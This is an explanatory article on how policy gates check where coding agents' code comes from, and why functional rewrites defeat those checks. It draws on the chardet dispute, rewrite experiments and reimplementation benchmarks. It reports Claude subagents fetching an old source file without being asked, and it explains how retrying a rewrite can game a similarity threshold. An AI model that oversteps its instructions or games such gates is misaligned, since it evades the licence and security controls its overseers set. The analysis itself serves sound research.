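# Functional reimplementation and the limits of provenance checks on agent-written code

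## Library bans and what provenance checks inspect

A library ban forbids a program's author to use, copy or depend on a particular software library. A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs call to do a job, such as fetching a web page or reading a date. Organisations ban libraries for reasons such as licence terms and known security holes, and the author is now often a coding agent. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model combined with a harness, the surrounding program that runs the model in a loop. Given a task in ordinary language, the agent plans, edits files, runs commands and tests the result until it finishes. It also chooses libraries, often without being told which ones to use.

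A prompt can state the ban, but the model may ignore it, so a policy gate has to enforce it. A policy gate is an automatic step that accepts or rejects the agent's change before it takes effect. A gate can run inside the harness. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode let users attach hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop and that can block an edit before it reaches the disk. A gate can also run at the shared repository on every pull request, a proposed set of changes awaiting review. GitHub documents a gate that blocks pull requests based on the licences or known vulnerabilities of the dependencies they introduce. A sample configuration from GitHub rejects the LGPL-2.0 and BSD-2-Clause licences, as well as vulnerabilities rated moderate or worse in development dependencies.

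In a provenance check, a gate inspects submitted code for evidence of where it came from. These checks differ mainly in how deeply the gate inspects the code.

### Declared dependencies

The shallowest check compares the names of banned libraries with a list of dependencies that the project itself keeps. A dependency is a library that a project needs in order to build or run, and a manifest is the file in which the project declares its direct dependencies, such as `package.json` for JavaScript or `requirements.txt` for Python. A package manager reads the manifest and downloads the packages from a registry, the public catalogue for that language. Manifests often permit a range of versions, and they leave out the libraries that those dependencies need. A lockfile records the exact versions of direct and indirect dependencies, as *What Is Under the Hood?* (2026) explains in a study of construction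 software. To find a banned library that a permitted one depends on, the check has to read the lockfile.

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, is a gate of this kind. It blocks stale declarations, meaning those that do not fetch the latest release of a package, but it could check for banned names instead with little change to the design. When the agent tries to write a manifest, a hook intercepts the write, extracts every dependency and looks up its latest release in the registry. If a declaration is stale or names a package that does not exist, YUL blocks the write and returns a message requesting a correction. It checks each retry the same way until the whole manifest passes and is written to disk. The hook also covers commands such as `npm install react@19.3.1`, which change the manifest indirectly. It allows the same command without a version because the package manager then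 fetches the latest release, but a ban would have to check the package name there too.

The team ran 60 programming tasks three times each, with and without the YUL gate, on Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and on OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without YUL, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 146 runs (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). With YUL, Opus first wrote a stale version in 42 runs and updated it to the latest release in 39 of them (93%) in response to YUL's message. DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54 runs (96%). In both DeepSeek failures, the model treated YUL's message as untrustworthy, sometimes as a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model. One Opus failure was a deliberate compatibility choice, and the other two involved part of the Rust manifest format that YUL does not parse.

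Those results are strong for an agent that declares what it uses, but they exclude runs in which the agent never declared the library that the researchers expected. Without the gate, that happened in 34 of 180 Opus runs and 40 of 180 DeepSeek runs. On the npm (JavaScript) tasks, only 9 of 30 Opus runs declared the library. Sharma and colleagues were studying stale versions, so it was reasonable to exclude the runs without a declaration. Those runs matter more for a library ban, because a manifest gate has nothing to check when an agent writes the feature itself.

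An agent can also declare a dependency in a form that the gate cannot read. Python's older `setup.py` is a program, and one DeepSeek run built its dependency list with the line `TEST_REQUIRES.append("mock")`. YUL cannot interpret this line without running it.

Agents seldom add dependencies to a project's manifest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 1.3% added a new dependency, while 21.8% imported an external library. Most of those imports presumably used libraries that the projects already had. A check that inspects only new declarations would therefore miss new uses of a library that the project installed before the organisation banned it.

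Some software never appears in a software bill of materials, a formal inventory of components. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a survey of more than 3,500 container images (packaged software environments) on the public site DockerHub, which found manually installed packages in 51% of them. Prominent tools for producing these inventories missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.

### Imports, file paths and vendored copies

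An import check looks at the code itself. Most languages expect a statement such as `import numpy` before a file uses a library, and a simple pattern search finds these statements, even for libraries the project hasn't declared. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (Rasheed, McPhee and colleagues, 2026) describes a BitTorrent component in Java that calls a function with a known vulnerability from Google's Guava library. The component's manifest doesn't list Guava, and the call works only because another dependency brings it in. A program can also load a library while running by using a name stored as text, a technique called reflection. The tool that Rasheed and colleagues built to find undeclared uses detected direct references but missed reflective ones.

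Vendoring a library means copying its source into one's own repository instead of declaring it as a dependency. The copy needs no manifest entry, so a manifest check cannot detect it. Developers have good reasons to vendor libraries, including control, reproducibility and availability (Singla and Davis, 2026). An import check may still find the copy if it keeps its name, and so may a path check, which looks for folder or file names such as `vendor/requests/`, but the agent can change these names. Import lines can be ambiguous even when nothing is renamed. Twist and Zhang dropped Rust from their study because they could not tell imports of a project's own packages from imports of outside ones.

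Renaming a package also hides it from most vulnerability scanners, which match on its recorded identity. Rasheed and colleagues gave four scanners an inventory that listed a vulnerable component of log4j, the Java logging library behind the 2021 Log4Shell flaw, under a different name. None recognised it, but three did when an inventory in one of the two standard formats recorded which component it was copied from. Anyone enforcing a ban can hardly rely on the agent to record this. The researchers expect such copies to become more common because AI code generators tend to write code inline and avoid dependencies.

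### File hashes and matching text

Checks that do not rely on names have to inspect content. A hash is a short value computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have identical hashes, so a gate can compare the hashes of submitted files with those of the banned library's files. Changing even one byte of a copied file changes its hash, so it no longer matches the original.

*Uncovering Hidden Inclusions of Vulnerable Dependencies in Real-World Java Projects* (Schott, Ponta and colleagues, 2026) describes Unshade, a tool that finds library copies hidden in compiled Java files. Unshade hashes each class twice, once unchanged and once with all package names stripped out. It reports a copy when the hashes of every class in a known library appear in the scanned file. The plain hashes find copies bundled unchanged into a larger file, and the stripped hashes find copies with new package names. Among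 1,808 popular Java projects on GitHub, 899 contained at least one hidden copy of a library version with a known vulnerability. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 7,680 copies, about three quarters of them unchanged and the rest renamed.

The subset test is strict, though. It misses an agent that copies thirty of a library's forty classes, or one that copies all forty and edits a single instruction in one of them. Unshade also scans a project's dependencies and not the project's own code, so a gate for agents would have to apply the method to that code.

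Text matching can still find shared code after edits because a matcher looks for stretches that two programs have in common, usually after discarding layout, comments and names. Jaralyzer, a scanner that Schott, Ponta and colleagues (2025) present in *Bytecode-centric Detection of Known-to-be-vulnerable Dependencies in Java Projects*, applies a related idea to compiled code. It compares the structure of individual methods and reports a match when the similarity is above a threshold. In a test on 56 libraries, GitHub's Dependabot, Google's OSV Scanner and a commercial scanner found none of the vulnerabilities under comparison once the researchers had bundled the libraries into a single file. On renamed copies, Jaralyzer found 74 of the 78 vulnerabilities that it and the open-source scanner OWASP Dependency-Check had both reported for the originals, while Dependency-Check found 56.

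In all such matching, shared text is evidence of a common source but doesn't show who copied from whom. One of Jaralyzer's false alarms, for example, reported a flaw of the web framework Apache Wicket in a different library, commons-fileupload, because Wicket's developers had copied the affected file from there.

A matcher also needs a copy of the original code for comparison. *Drop the Golden Apples* (2025) notes that scanners for C and C++ depend on a database of known libraries and lose accuracy where it is incomplete. This is less of a problem for a ban on one named library, because the gate's owner can store every release of it.

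The table below applies the five checks to three ways of bringing in a banned library. Here, a renamed copy means a vendored copy with new folder and package names.

| Check | Declared dependency | Vendored copy, unchanged | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest or lockfile | Yes | No | No |
| Import statements | Yes, except under reflection | If the copy keeps its name | No |
| File paths | No, the files sit outside the repository | If folder or file names survive | No |
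| File hashes | Only if the gate also scans downloaded packages | Yes | Only if the tool strips the names first |
| Matching text | Only if the gate also scans downloaded packages | Yes | Yes, while enough of the text survives |

### The four clone types

Researchers call two similar pieces of code "clones" and sort them into four types. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) defines each type by how the two pieces differ. The examples here all vary one Python fragment that sums the whole numbers from 0 to n: `t = 0`, then `for i in range(n + 1): t += i`.

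| Type | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout, whitespace and comments only | The same two lines with the comment `# running total` |
| 2 | Also names, types or literal values | `s = 0`, then `for k in range(n + 1): s += k` |
| 3 | Also some statements, which the copy adds, drops or changes | The same loop with `print(t)` after it |
| 4 | The syntax as a whole, with the same functionality | `t = n * (n + 1) // 2` |

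A plain hash of the source file fails even on Type 1, since adding a comment changes the bytes. Text matchers can handle the first three types. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* that JPlag and MOSS, two established matchers, are not designed to detect Type 4. A reimplementation, which is new code that reproduces the behaviour of existing software without reusing its text, is Type 4.

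The boundary between Type 3 and Type 4 clones is vague. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, point out that common definitions of Type 3 put no limit on how many statements may change. Some definitions of Type 4 require identical functionality, while other work accepts similar behaviour. This difference matters even for the toy example. The loop and the formula agree for every n from 0 upwards, but at n = −2 the loop gives 0 and the formula gives 1, so whether they count as the same function depends on whether anyone will pass in a negative number.

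### Origin, function and effects

A library ban does not distinguish between where code came from, what function it computes, and what effects it has when it runs. Nobody needs to separate these for a declared dependency, because all three can be identified from the library's name.

Code that an agent writes itself can have the same function or effects as a banned library without sharing its origin. For example, a ban might cover a library for sending web requests. A renamed copy shares the library's origin, function and effects. A version that the agent writes from scratch can compute the same function and open the same network connections. The agent may also write a short script that passes a file to a command-line upload tool. That script has neither the library's text nor most of its functions, but it still sends data off the machine.

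Origin is also not always clear-cut. An agent can write entirely new text with the original open in its workspace, and this possibility is central to the 2026 licence dispute over the Python library chardet. The five checks all look for evidence of origin, and the shallower ones inspect only names.

### What a ban may be for

Which of these questions matters depends on why the organisation banned the library. Five purposes cover most cases.

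- The organisation may object to the licence. A copyleft licence such as the GNU GPL lets anyone modify and redistribute a program on condition that derived works carry the same terms, and the related AGPL extends the condition to software offered over a network. A company that sells closed software may want no such code in its products. This is a question of origin.
- The library may contain known vulnerabilities or be outright malicious. Singla and Davis cite a count by the security company Sonatype of more than 1.23 million known malicious packages in the major registries, over 454,000 of them newly identified in 2025. A flaw travels with copied code, so origin is a useful warning sign, but the harm comes from what the code does when it runs. New code can also repeat an old mistake.
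- An approved-supplier rule admits only components that the organisation has vetted, or whose maintainers it trusts to keep them up to date. The security foundation OWASP, as Rasheed and colleagues report, counts unmaintained software, untracked dependencies and unapproved changes among the top risks of open-source software. Origin matters here because someone has to answer for the code later.
- Some rules exist to prevent home-made security code. They require a reviewed library for jobs such as encryption or password checking and forbid substitutes, so an agent that reimplements the library commits the very violation that the rule is meant to stop. Singla and Davis make the case for replacing narrow dependencies with generated code, and even they rate security-sensitive logic as a riskier candidate.
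- Finally, the library may merely stand in for a function or effect that the organisation does not want, such as recognising faces or sending data off the machine. Code that does the same thing defeats the purpose of such a ban, whoever wrote it.

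## Why a rewrite leaves no reliable textual trace

Text matching can recognise a renamed copy, but code that an agent writes anew is harder to recognise, and how much harder depends on how the matcher scores two programs. JPlag and MOSS are matchers that come from university teaching, where instructors use them to find students who copied each other's programs.

### How JPlag scores two programs

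JPlag first converts each program into a string of tokens, as Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen explain in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*. Each token stands for a structural element such as the start of a loop, an assignment or a call. The Java line `while (System.in.read() != -1) count++;` becomes four tokens: a call, the start of a while loop, an assignment and the end of the loop. This step discards layout, comments, names and literal values. The default token set also leaves out the operators inside expressions.

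JPlag then looks for the longest run of tokens that both strings contain. It marks that run as a tile, so that no later match can reuse its tokens, and searches the remainder for the next longest run. It stops when no remaining run reaches a minimum length, which by default was 9 tokens in the original Java version and is 12 for Python today. The similarity score is the share of the two programs that the tiles cover:

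sim(A, B) = 2 × (tokens covered by tiles) / (length of A + length of B)

Suppose one program has 1,000 tokens, another has 3,000, and their tiles add up to 500 tokens. The score is 2 × 500 / 4,000, or 25%. JPlag can also give the overlap as a share of each program, here 50% of the shorter and 17% of the longer. The larger of these two shares is the maximum similarity, and people who quote a JPlag score do not always say which measure they used.

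The minimum length excludes coincidental matches, but a copier can exploit it. Inserting one statement into the middle of a 16-token run splits it into two runs of eight, and neither counts if the minimum is nine. To find out which disguises work, Prechelt and colleagues asked volunteers to alter twelve student programs so that a detector would miss the copying. Most spent between 7 and 40 minutes on it. Renaming variables, reformatting and changing constants had no effect, because none of these changes the tokens. Reordering declarations fooled JPlag about 15% of the time. Deeper edits, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or moving part of an expression into a temporary variable, hid the affected code in 122 of 134 cases.

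With a similarity cutoff of 50%, JPlag caught 92% of the copied pairs among the longer programs and 73% among the short ones. To avoid detection, a copier has to break up every long run of matching code, and few of the volunteers had the patience to do that. An agent asked for a new design breaks up most of these runs in the course of writing it.

Newer versions of JPlag resist some of these edits. *Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) uses a graph of dependencies between statements to defeat tools that pad a copied program with extra statements. This helps when the original statements are still in the program, but a rewrite replaces them.

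### How MOSS selects fingerprints

MOSS compares samples of the text, using a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken describe in *Winnowing*. It first removes layout and replaces every variable name with the same symbol. It then cuts the text into k-grams, which are overlapping stretches of k characters, and hashes each one. Storing every hash would take too much space, so MOSS slides a window along the sequence of hashes and keeps only the smallest hash in each window.

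The paper's example has k = 5 and a window of four hashes. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so MOSS keeps the smallest, 17. The next holds 74, 42, 17 and 98. The smallest is the same 17, so MOSS records nothing new. Repeating this reduces the example's 17 hashes to five fingerprints. Where two programs contain the same long stretch, their windows hold the same hashes, so MOSS picks the same fingerprint from both.

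With window size w, any shared stretch of at least w + k − 1 characters (eight in the example) is certain to produce a common fingerprint. Stretches shorter than k never match, which is how MOSS avoids reporting common idioms. Moving a large block of code elsewhere in the file or adding new code around it changes little. But the guarantee covers only text that two programs share after the clean-up, and a rewrite may share very little with the original.

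### CRC-32 written twice

CRC-32 is a standard checksum for detecting accidental damage to data. It treats the data as one long binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. The first version below works through the data bit by bit:

```python
def crc32(data):
    crc = 0xFFFFFFFF
    for byte in data:
        crc ^= byte
        for _ in range(8):
            if crc & 1:
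                crc = (crc >> 1) ^ 0xEDB88320
            else:
                crc >>= 1
    return crc ^ 0xFFFFFFFF
```

The second handles four bits at a time by looking up precomputed results in a table:

```python
T = (0x00000000, 0x1DB71064, 0x3B6E20C8, 0x26D930AC,
     0x76DC4190, 0x6B6B51F4, 0x4DB26158, 0x5005713C,
     0xEDB88320, 0xF00F9344, 0xD6D6A3E8, 0xCB61B38C,
     0x9B64C2B0, 0x86D3D2D4, 0xA00AE278, 0xBDBDF21C)

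def checksum(buf):
    r = 0xFFFFFFFF
    for b in buf:
        r = T[(r ^ b) & 15] ^ (r >> 4)
        r = T[(r ^ (b >> 4)) & 15] ^ (r >> 4)
    return r ^ 0xFFFFFFFF
```

Both functions compute the same checksum for any sequence of bytes. For the customary test input, the text `123456789`, they return 0xCBF43926. With a coarse token set like the one in the original JPlag, they reduce to these strings:

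```
loop:   function, assign, for, assign, call, for, if, assign,
        else, assign, end-if, end-for, end-for, return, end-function
table:  assign, function, assign, for, assign, assign,
        end-for, return, end-function
```

The longest run in common has four tokens (function, assign, for, assign) and the next has three (end-for, return, end-function). Neither reaches the minimum of 9 or 12, so the score is 0%. Lowering the minimum to 3 would raise it to 2 × 7 / (15 + 9), or 58%, but only because both routines are functions containing a loop. The example slightly overstates how well a rewrite avoids detection. The table version is so short that even an exact copy would fall below the 12-token minimum, and many real table versions build their table at start-up with the same bit loop as the first program, so a matcher would find more in common.

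Both programs contain one distinctive number, the polynomial 0xEDB88320. The loop mixes it in, and the table has it as its ninth entry. JPlag discards literal values, so the number adds nothing to its score, but a gate could search for it directly. The search would find both programs, along with every other CRC-32 routine that writes the number in this form. A different polynomial would produce a different checksum, so the number is a task-imposed fact, meaning a feature that any program for the same task tends to contain. Finding it shows what the code is for, but not where it came from. A program could also easily avoid a match by writing the number in decimal, as 3988292384.

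### The chardet dispute

In March 2026 a similarity score became evidence in a public argument about a rewrite of chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. On 2 March Blanchard published version 7.0.0 under the same package name but with the permissive MIT licence, describing it as a ground-up rewrite. Anthropic's Claude had written the code under Blanchard's direction.

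Two days later Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides. Pilgrim considered it irrelevant that the code was new, because the maintainers "had ample exposure to the originally licensed code" and using a code generator gave them no extra rights. Blanchard admitted the exposure, but argued that keeping authors away from the original is only a way to produce independent code, and that one can measure independence in the result. His evidence was a JPlag comparison in which version 7.0.0 had a maximum similarity of 1.29% with the previous release, while other releases scored mostly between 80% and 93%.

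Derived code can still have a low similarity score. Corbet (2026) argues in *The relicensing of chardet* that if a model translated chardet into Lisp, the similarity would be quite low, yet most people would agree that the new code derived from the old.

Blanchard's later account, *chardet rewrite controversy*, is unusually detailed and describes the three matches behind the score (1.30% in this version). They total 47 tokens, and nothing in them suggests copying. One pairs two unrelated blocks of import statements, another pairs the routine set-up of two command-line tools, and the third pairs a list of language codes with a series of variables being set to false.

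A reader could not have inferred from the 1.29% figure what Claude had seen of chardet's old code or learned about the library in training. The same account shows that Claude did see old code. Blanchard started from an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the existing source, but the session transcripts show that he later pointed it to several old files, which he says were almost entirely his own work. After the new detection engine was complete, Claude's subagents (helper agents that it starts for part of a task) also fetched a 567-line file from the old detector without being asked. Claude had also learned about chardet in training and could describe the library's internal design from memory, with some mistakes.

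Some data is identical in both versions, such as the list of plain characters that stand in for typographic ones in older encodings. Blanchard argues that the encodings dictate these pairs, so any author would arrive at them. That is plausible, but Claude had also read the old file that contained them, so the match doesn't establish whether Claude copied the pairs or worked them out from the encodings.

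The maintainer regards version 6.0.0 as a derivative of 5.2.0 and left it under the LGPL. In his table of scores, however, the two versions have an average similarity of only 3.30%, with a maximum of 80.05%. The old detection code had carried over unchanged, but so much new material surrounded it that the average was low. A provenance check based on the average would have passed this release.

Whether 7.0.0 is legally a derived work is a separate question. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring that licence, because nobody had identified protected material that survived in the new code. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker says this is probably the right analysis under copyright law. JPlag can help assess what survived in the text, but Pilgrim's objection was about what the authors had seen.

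### Sixty-nine rewrites with the original at hand

The chardet score would mean more if rewrites made with the original code in view reliably scored higher. Moumoula and colleagues tested this in August and September 2026 by having coding agents rewrite copyleft projects that were in the agents' workspace. They used the six most-starred Python projects on GitHub that met their criteria, ranging from 911 to 9,951 lines. These included a face-swapping tool, a speech generator and a program for setting up private networks.

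A human operator opened a copy of the project in GitHub Copilot's agent mode, pasted in one of several fixed prompts and typed only "Continue" if the agent stopped early. The mildest prompt asked for a line-by-line rewrite with new names and the same files. A stronger one also asked for a different programming style, and the strongest asked for a new architecture from the ground up. None asked the agent to get round a licence or disguise copying. In a second session the agent received a test harness that ran the original and the rewrite on the same five or six inputs and checked that the outputs were close enough. The agent repaired its rewrite until the tests passed, and while doing so it could read the original but not copy its modules or call it.

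Five models each rewrote the face-swapping tool under all three prompts, producing 15 of the 69 rewrites. All 15 eventually passed the harness, though 14 needed the repair session. Rewriting took a median of 18 minutes and half a million tokens of dialogue, and repair took another 15 minutes and just under a million tokens. Median JPlag similarity was 64% for the line-by-line prompt, 51% for the change of style and 22% for the new architecture. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 22% or less under every prompt, while GPT-5.4 mini had its highest score, 75%, under the new-architecture prompt because it left old files beside the new ones.

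The other 54 rewrites all used the ground-up prompt, with three models each rewriting the six projects three times. Of these, 42 scored below 25% similarity, the researchers' working threshold, and 34 of the 42 also passed the harness. The median score was 12.6%. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, which gives a rough background level, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against the program they were made from.

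Repeating the same job gave very different similarity scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the networking tool three times under identical conditions and scored 48.2%, 2.2% and 38.7%. Across the experiment, differences between runs of the same configuration accounted for 61% of the variance in similarity, the choice of project for 14%, and the choice of model for 0.1%. The rest came from particular pairings of project and model. In 7 of the 18 pairings, the three runs fell on both sides of the 25% line. Some of the spread comes from original files that the agent failed to remove, as in one run that scored 80.4%. Some comes from agents restructuring the code again during repair, which lowered three of the networking tool's scores by 33 to 66 points. But when the team used the scores from before repair, differences between identical runs still accounted for 54% of the variance.

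The harness's test cases execute only 20% to 58% of the lines in the originals, so a pass means that the rewrite does the main job on a handful of inputs. Six of the eight failures were on the speech generator, where the tests compare audio.

### Imports and constants as evidence

Because token similarity fades, the team looked for subtler traces. They listed each original's external imports and a "fingerprint" of its distinctive strings, numbers, function names and settings. Then they measured retention, the share of those items that appears in another program. On average, the 54 rewrites retained 53.6% of the imports and 47.7% of the fingerprint, compared with 9.8% and 12.7% for unrelated projects. Taken alone, these figures suggest that retention can be used to detect rewrites.

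Most of what looked like a trace of the original came from the task, as with the CRC polynomial. For each project, one of the researchers wrote an independent control program from a description of what the software does, with a different layout and different names. The controls contained 54% of the original's imports, the same share as the rewrites. A face-swapping tool, for example, imports the same few image and face-recognition libraries whoever writes it. Of a somewhat larger set of fingerprint facts, the controls contained 49.7% and the rewrites 44.5%.

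| Project | Similarity of nine rewrites: median (range) | Below 25% | Passed harness | Fingerprint kept by rewrites | Fingerprint in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-Live-Cam (face swapping) | 9.1% (1.8–29.4%) | 7 | 9 | 41.5% | 44.0% |
| algo (private networks) | 6.8% (2.2–48.2%) | 7 | 9 | 49.3% | 17.8% |
| agenticSeek (local AI agent) | 14.0% (5.7–28.3%) | 8 | 9 | 42.4% | 71.1% |
| ChatTTS (speech) | 16.5% (9.1–36.7%) | 7 | 3 | 49.0% | 42.9% |
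| PDFMathTranslate (PDF translation) | 11.1% (4.8–19.0%) | 9 | 8 | 31.5% | 48.0% |
| heretic (removes refusals from language models) | 26.0% (5.5–80.4%) | 4 | 8 | 53.2% | 74.1% |

Moumoula and colleagues used the AUC to measure how well each signal separates rewrites from controls. Here the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rewrite retains more of the signal than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.45 for imports and 0.40 for fingerprints. A gate that rejected any program with at least 40% of the fingerprint would have rejected five of the six controls.

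These figures rest on one control for each of six projects, so the uncertainty is wide. The 95% interval for fingerprints runs from 0.15 to 0.67, a range that could include a useful signal. The controls are also less independent than they might seem, because the same person wrote all six after reading the originals and extended them after the first retention results came in. Extending the control changed the result for the face-swapping tool, whose rewrites retained 8.3 points more than the first version of the control but 2.5 points less than the final one. The networking tool's rewrites may still carry a real trace of the source. They retained far more than the control did, and still retained more when the researchers compared only the one module that both programs cover.

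Five of the six projects are applications built on machine-learning libraries, and much of their code calls other people's software. Fingerprints might also work better on a library with its own algorithms, such as chardet. But retention rose and fell with token similarity in all six projects, so the fingerprint helped mostly where JPlag had already detected similarity.

### Reading a high score and a low one

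A high similarity score is good evidence of copying. Unrelated repositories scored at most 10.5%, so coincidence can hardly explain a score of 60% or 70%. Similarity is weaker evidence when the programs are small. In one exercise from JPlag's original tests, the obvious solution was about 43 lines long, and seven of the eleven pairs that JPlag flagged were not copies.

A low score is weak evidence of independence, as Moumoula and colleagues say in their abstract. Their conclusion that it is evidence of neither copying nor independence is, taken strictly, slightly too strong. A score below 25% favours independence to the extent that independent programs get such scores more often than rewrites do. Since 78% of the ground-up rewrites scored below 25%, such a score could raise the odds of independence by a factor of 1.3 at most, even if every independent program scored that low. Anyone who can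 choose among several runs can remove even this weak evidence, because in all 18 pairings of project and model at least one of the three runs scored below 25%.

Chardet's 1.29% is lower than the score of any of the 69 rewrites, the lowest of which was 1.8%, even though chardet's figure is a maximum and theirs are means. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent with access to the source would readily score as low as chardet. It also doesn't show what an agent would score with only a specification, because the team ran no such trials. The controls can't show this either, because the researchers accepted only controls that JPlag scored at 0%.

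The variation between runs is a problem for a policy gate that, like YUL, lets the agent try again after a rejection. If the gate uses a similarity threshold, each retry produces another score from the same wide distribution, and the agent can keep retrying until one is low enough to pass. In 16 of the 18 pairings, three attempts were enough to produce a rewrite that scored below 25% and also passed the harness.

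## How well AI agents reimplement software

The agents in the experiment by Moumoula and colleagues could read the original code while they rewrote it. An agent under a library ban may have less information, perhaps only the documentation and what the model learned in training. Two benchmarks from 2026 come close to that situation for whole programs, since the agent can run the original but can't read its code.

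### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild 200 open-source programs from GitHub without their source code. For each one, the agent receives the compiled program and its user documentation, and has to write source code and a build script that produce a program with the same behaviour. It can use any language and any design. File permissions let the agent run the original program but not open or decompile it. The agent has no internet access, because models that had it often looked up the source.

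The programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million, with a median of 8,635. They include small command-line tools as well as the database SQLite, the PHP interpreter and the video converter FFmpeg. To score the rewrites, the researchers had a separate agent try varied inputs on each original and record the responses as tests, with a median of 770 per program. Each test compares something a user could observe, such as printed text, an exit code or a file. The agent doing the rewriting never sees the tests. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests ran 80% of the source lines on average, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests.

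At the benchmark's launch on 6 May 2026, none of nine models passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Six models did not reach 95% on any program. All the models did better on small tools, such as the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or PHP.

Passing every test is a strict standard, though. The agent that wrote the tests could read the source, and it kept adding tests for lines it hadn't yet reached. Some tests may cover behaviour that an outsider would have little reason to try. The researchers found no test that used an undocumented option. The rewriting agent could discover any tested behaviour by running the original program, but it would have to think of the right command first. On 88 of the 200 programs, at least one model met the looser standard of passing three quarters of the tests. A single failed test can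 reveal a basic flaw, so this doesn't mean that three quarters of the features worked.

In 98% of runs, the models submitted their work before reaching the limits of six hours and 1,000 steps. The average cost per program was $0.33 for GPT-5.4 and $3.81 for Opus 4.7.

The score of zero lasted less than a week. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported by 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved a first task and clearly beaten Opus 4.7 on every measure. GPT-5.5 used C for that task at one reasoning setting and Python at the other. The launch scores therefore reflect the models of spring 2026 and are best read as a minimum for later ones.

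Across all runs at launch, only half the rewrites were in the original's language, and a text matcher has little to compare when a Go program is rewritten in Python. The structure changed too. Among the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median rewrite had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the median original.

The models had probably seen many of these programs in training. To find out how much they relied on memory, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required the models to write each program in a different programming language from the original. Both Opus models scored noticeably lower, all three GPT models scored 4.2% higher, and the rest hardly changed. Most of the models evidently didn't depend on reproducing the original code word for word, though they could still have translated code they remembered.

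### MirrorCode

Agents do much better when they have more time and can see some of the tests. The research group Epoch AI developed the *MirrorCode* benchmark with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and released it in June 2026. Its 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and cryptographic tools. One of the larger ones is pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code.

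As in ProgramBench, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation but has no source code or internet access, so it can't download third-party libraries. Unlike in ProgramBench, it can check its work against a set of visible tests as often as it likes. Epoch AI holds back an average of 34% of the tests, so an agent can't succeed by storing the expected answers in a table. To solve a task, the rewrite has to print exactly what the original prints on every test, including the hidden ones. Scoring takes place on a separate system without the original program, so a rewrite that calls the original fails.

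Opus 4.7 had the highest score at launch, 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every model failed on the most complex programs. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

The developers' best-known example is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates. That counts as a failure under the benchmark's rule, although most gotree users would never notice the difference. Larger programs cost more. A single run on one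 of the largest tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take weeks to months of human work.

Memorisation could also have helped the models here, since the original programs are open source and all but three of the targets are publicly available as part of the benchmark. Epoch AI screened the models for signs that they had memorised the programs. The models rebuilt some programs without showing such signs and failed to rebuild others despite showing them. The developers conclude that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed.

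Opus 4.7 solved more than half of MirrorCode but none of ProgramBench. The two benchmarks use different programs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but MirrorCode's visible tests and larger budget probably explain much of the gap. An agent replacing a banned open-source library often works in conditions closer to MirrorCode's, because such libraries usually publish their tests with their code.

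### Replacing only the part a project uses

Both benchmarks require a complete program, but a project seldom needs a complete library. Singla and Davis tested the smaller task of reimplementing only what a project needs. They chose nine JavaScript and TypeScript libraries and 20 public projects that used each one, for a total of 180 project-library pairs. At the start, every project built cleanly and passed its own checks, which included tests, builds and linters (tools that look for errors and poor style in source code).

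For each project-library pair, an agent found where the project used the library, replaced those uses with local code and removed the dependency. It then ran the checks and repaired whatever failed. The agent aimed to match the library's behavior only on the calls the project makes and the inputs it passes. On average, the replacements' interfaces were 93% smaller than the originals'.

Of 64,634 checks that passed before the change, 64,477 still passed afterwards, or 99.8%. In 166 of the 180 projects nothing broke.

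| Library | What it does | Checks passing before | Checks failing after | Projects with no failures (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoid | Generates identifiers | 2,118 | 0 | 20 |
| zod | Validates data | 7,993 | 0 | 20 |
| chalk | Colours terminal text | 4,716 | 1 | 19 |
| change-case | Converts text between naming styles | 20,917 | 37 | 19 |
| semver | Compares version numbers | 5,111 | 2 | 18 |
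| postcss | Transforms style sheets | 2,292 | 3 | 18 |
| axios | Sends web requests | 7,513 | 4 | 18 |
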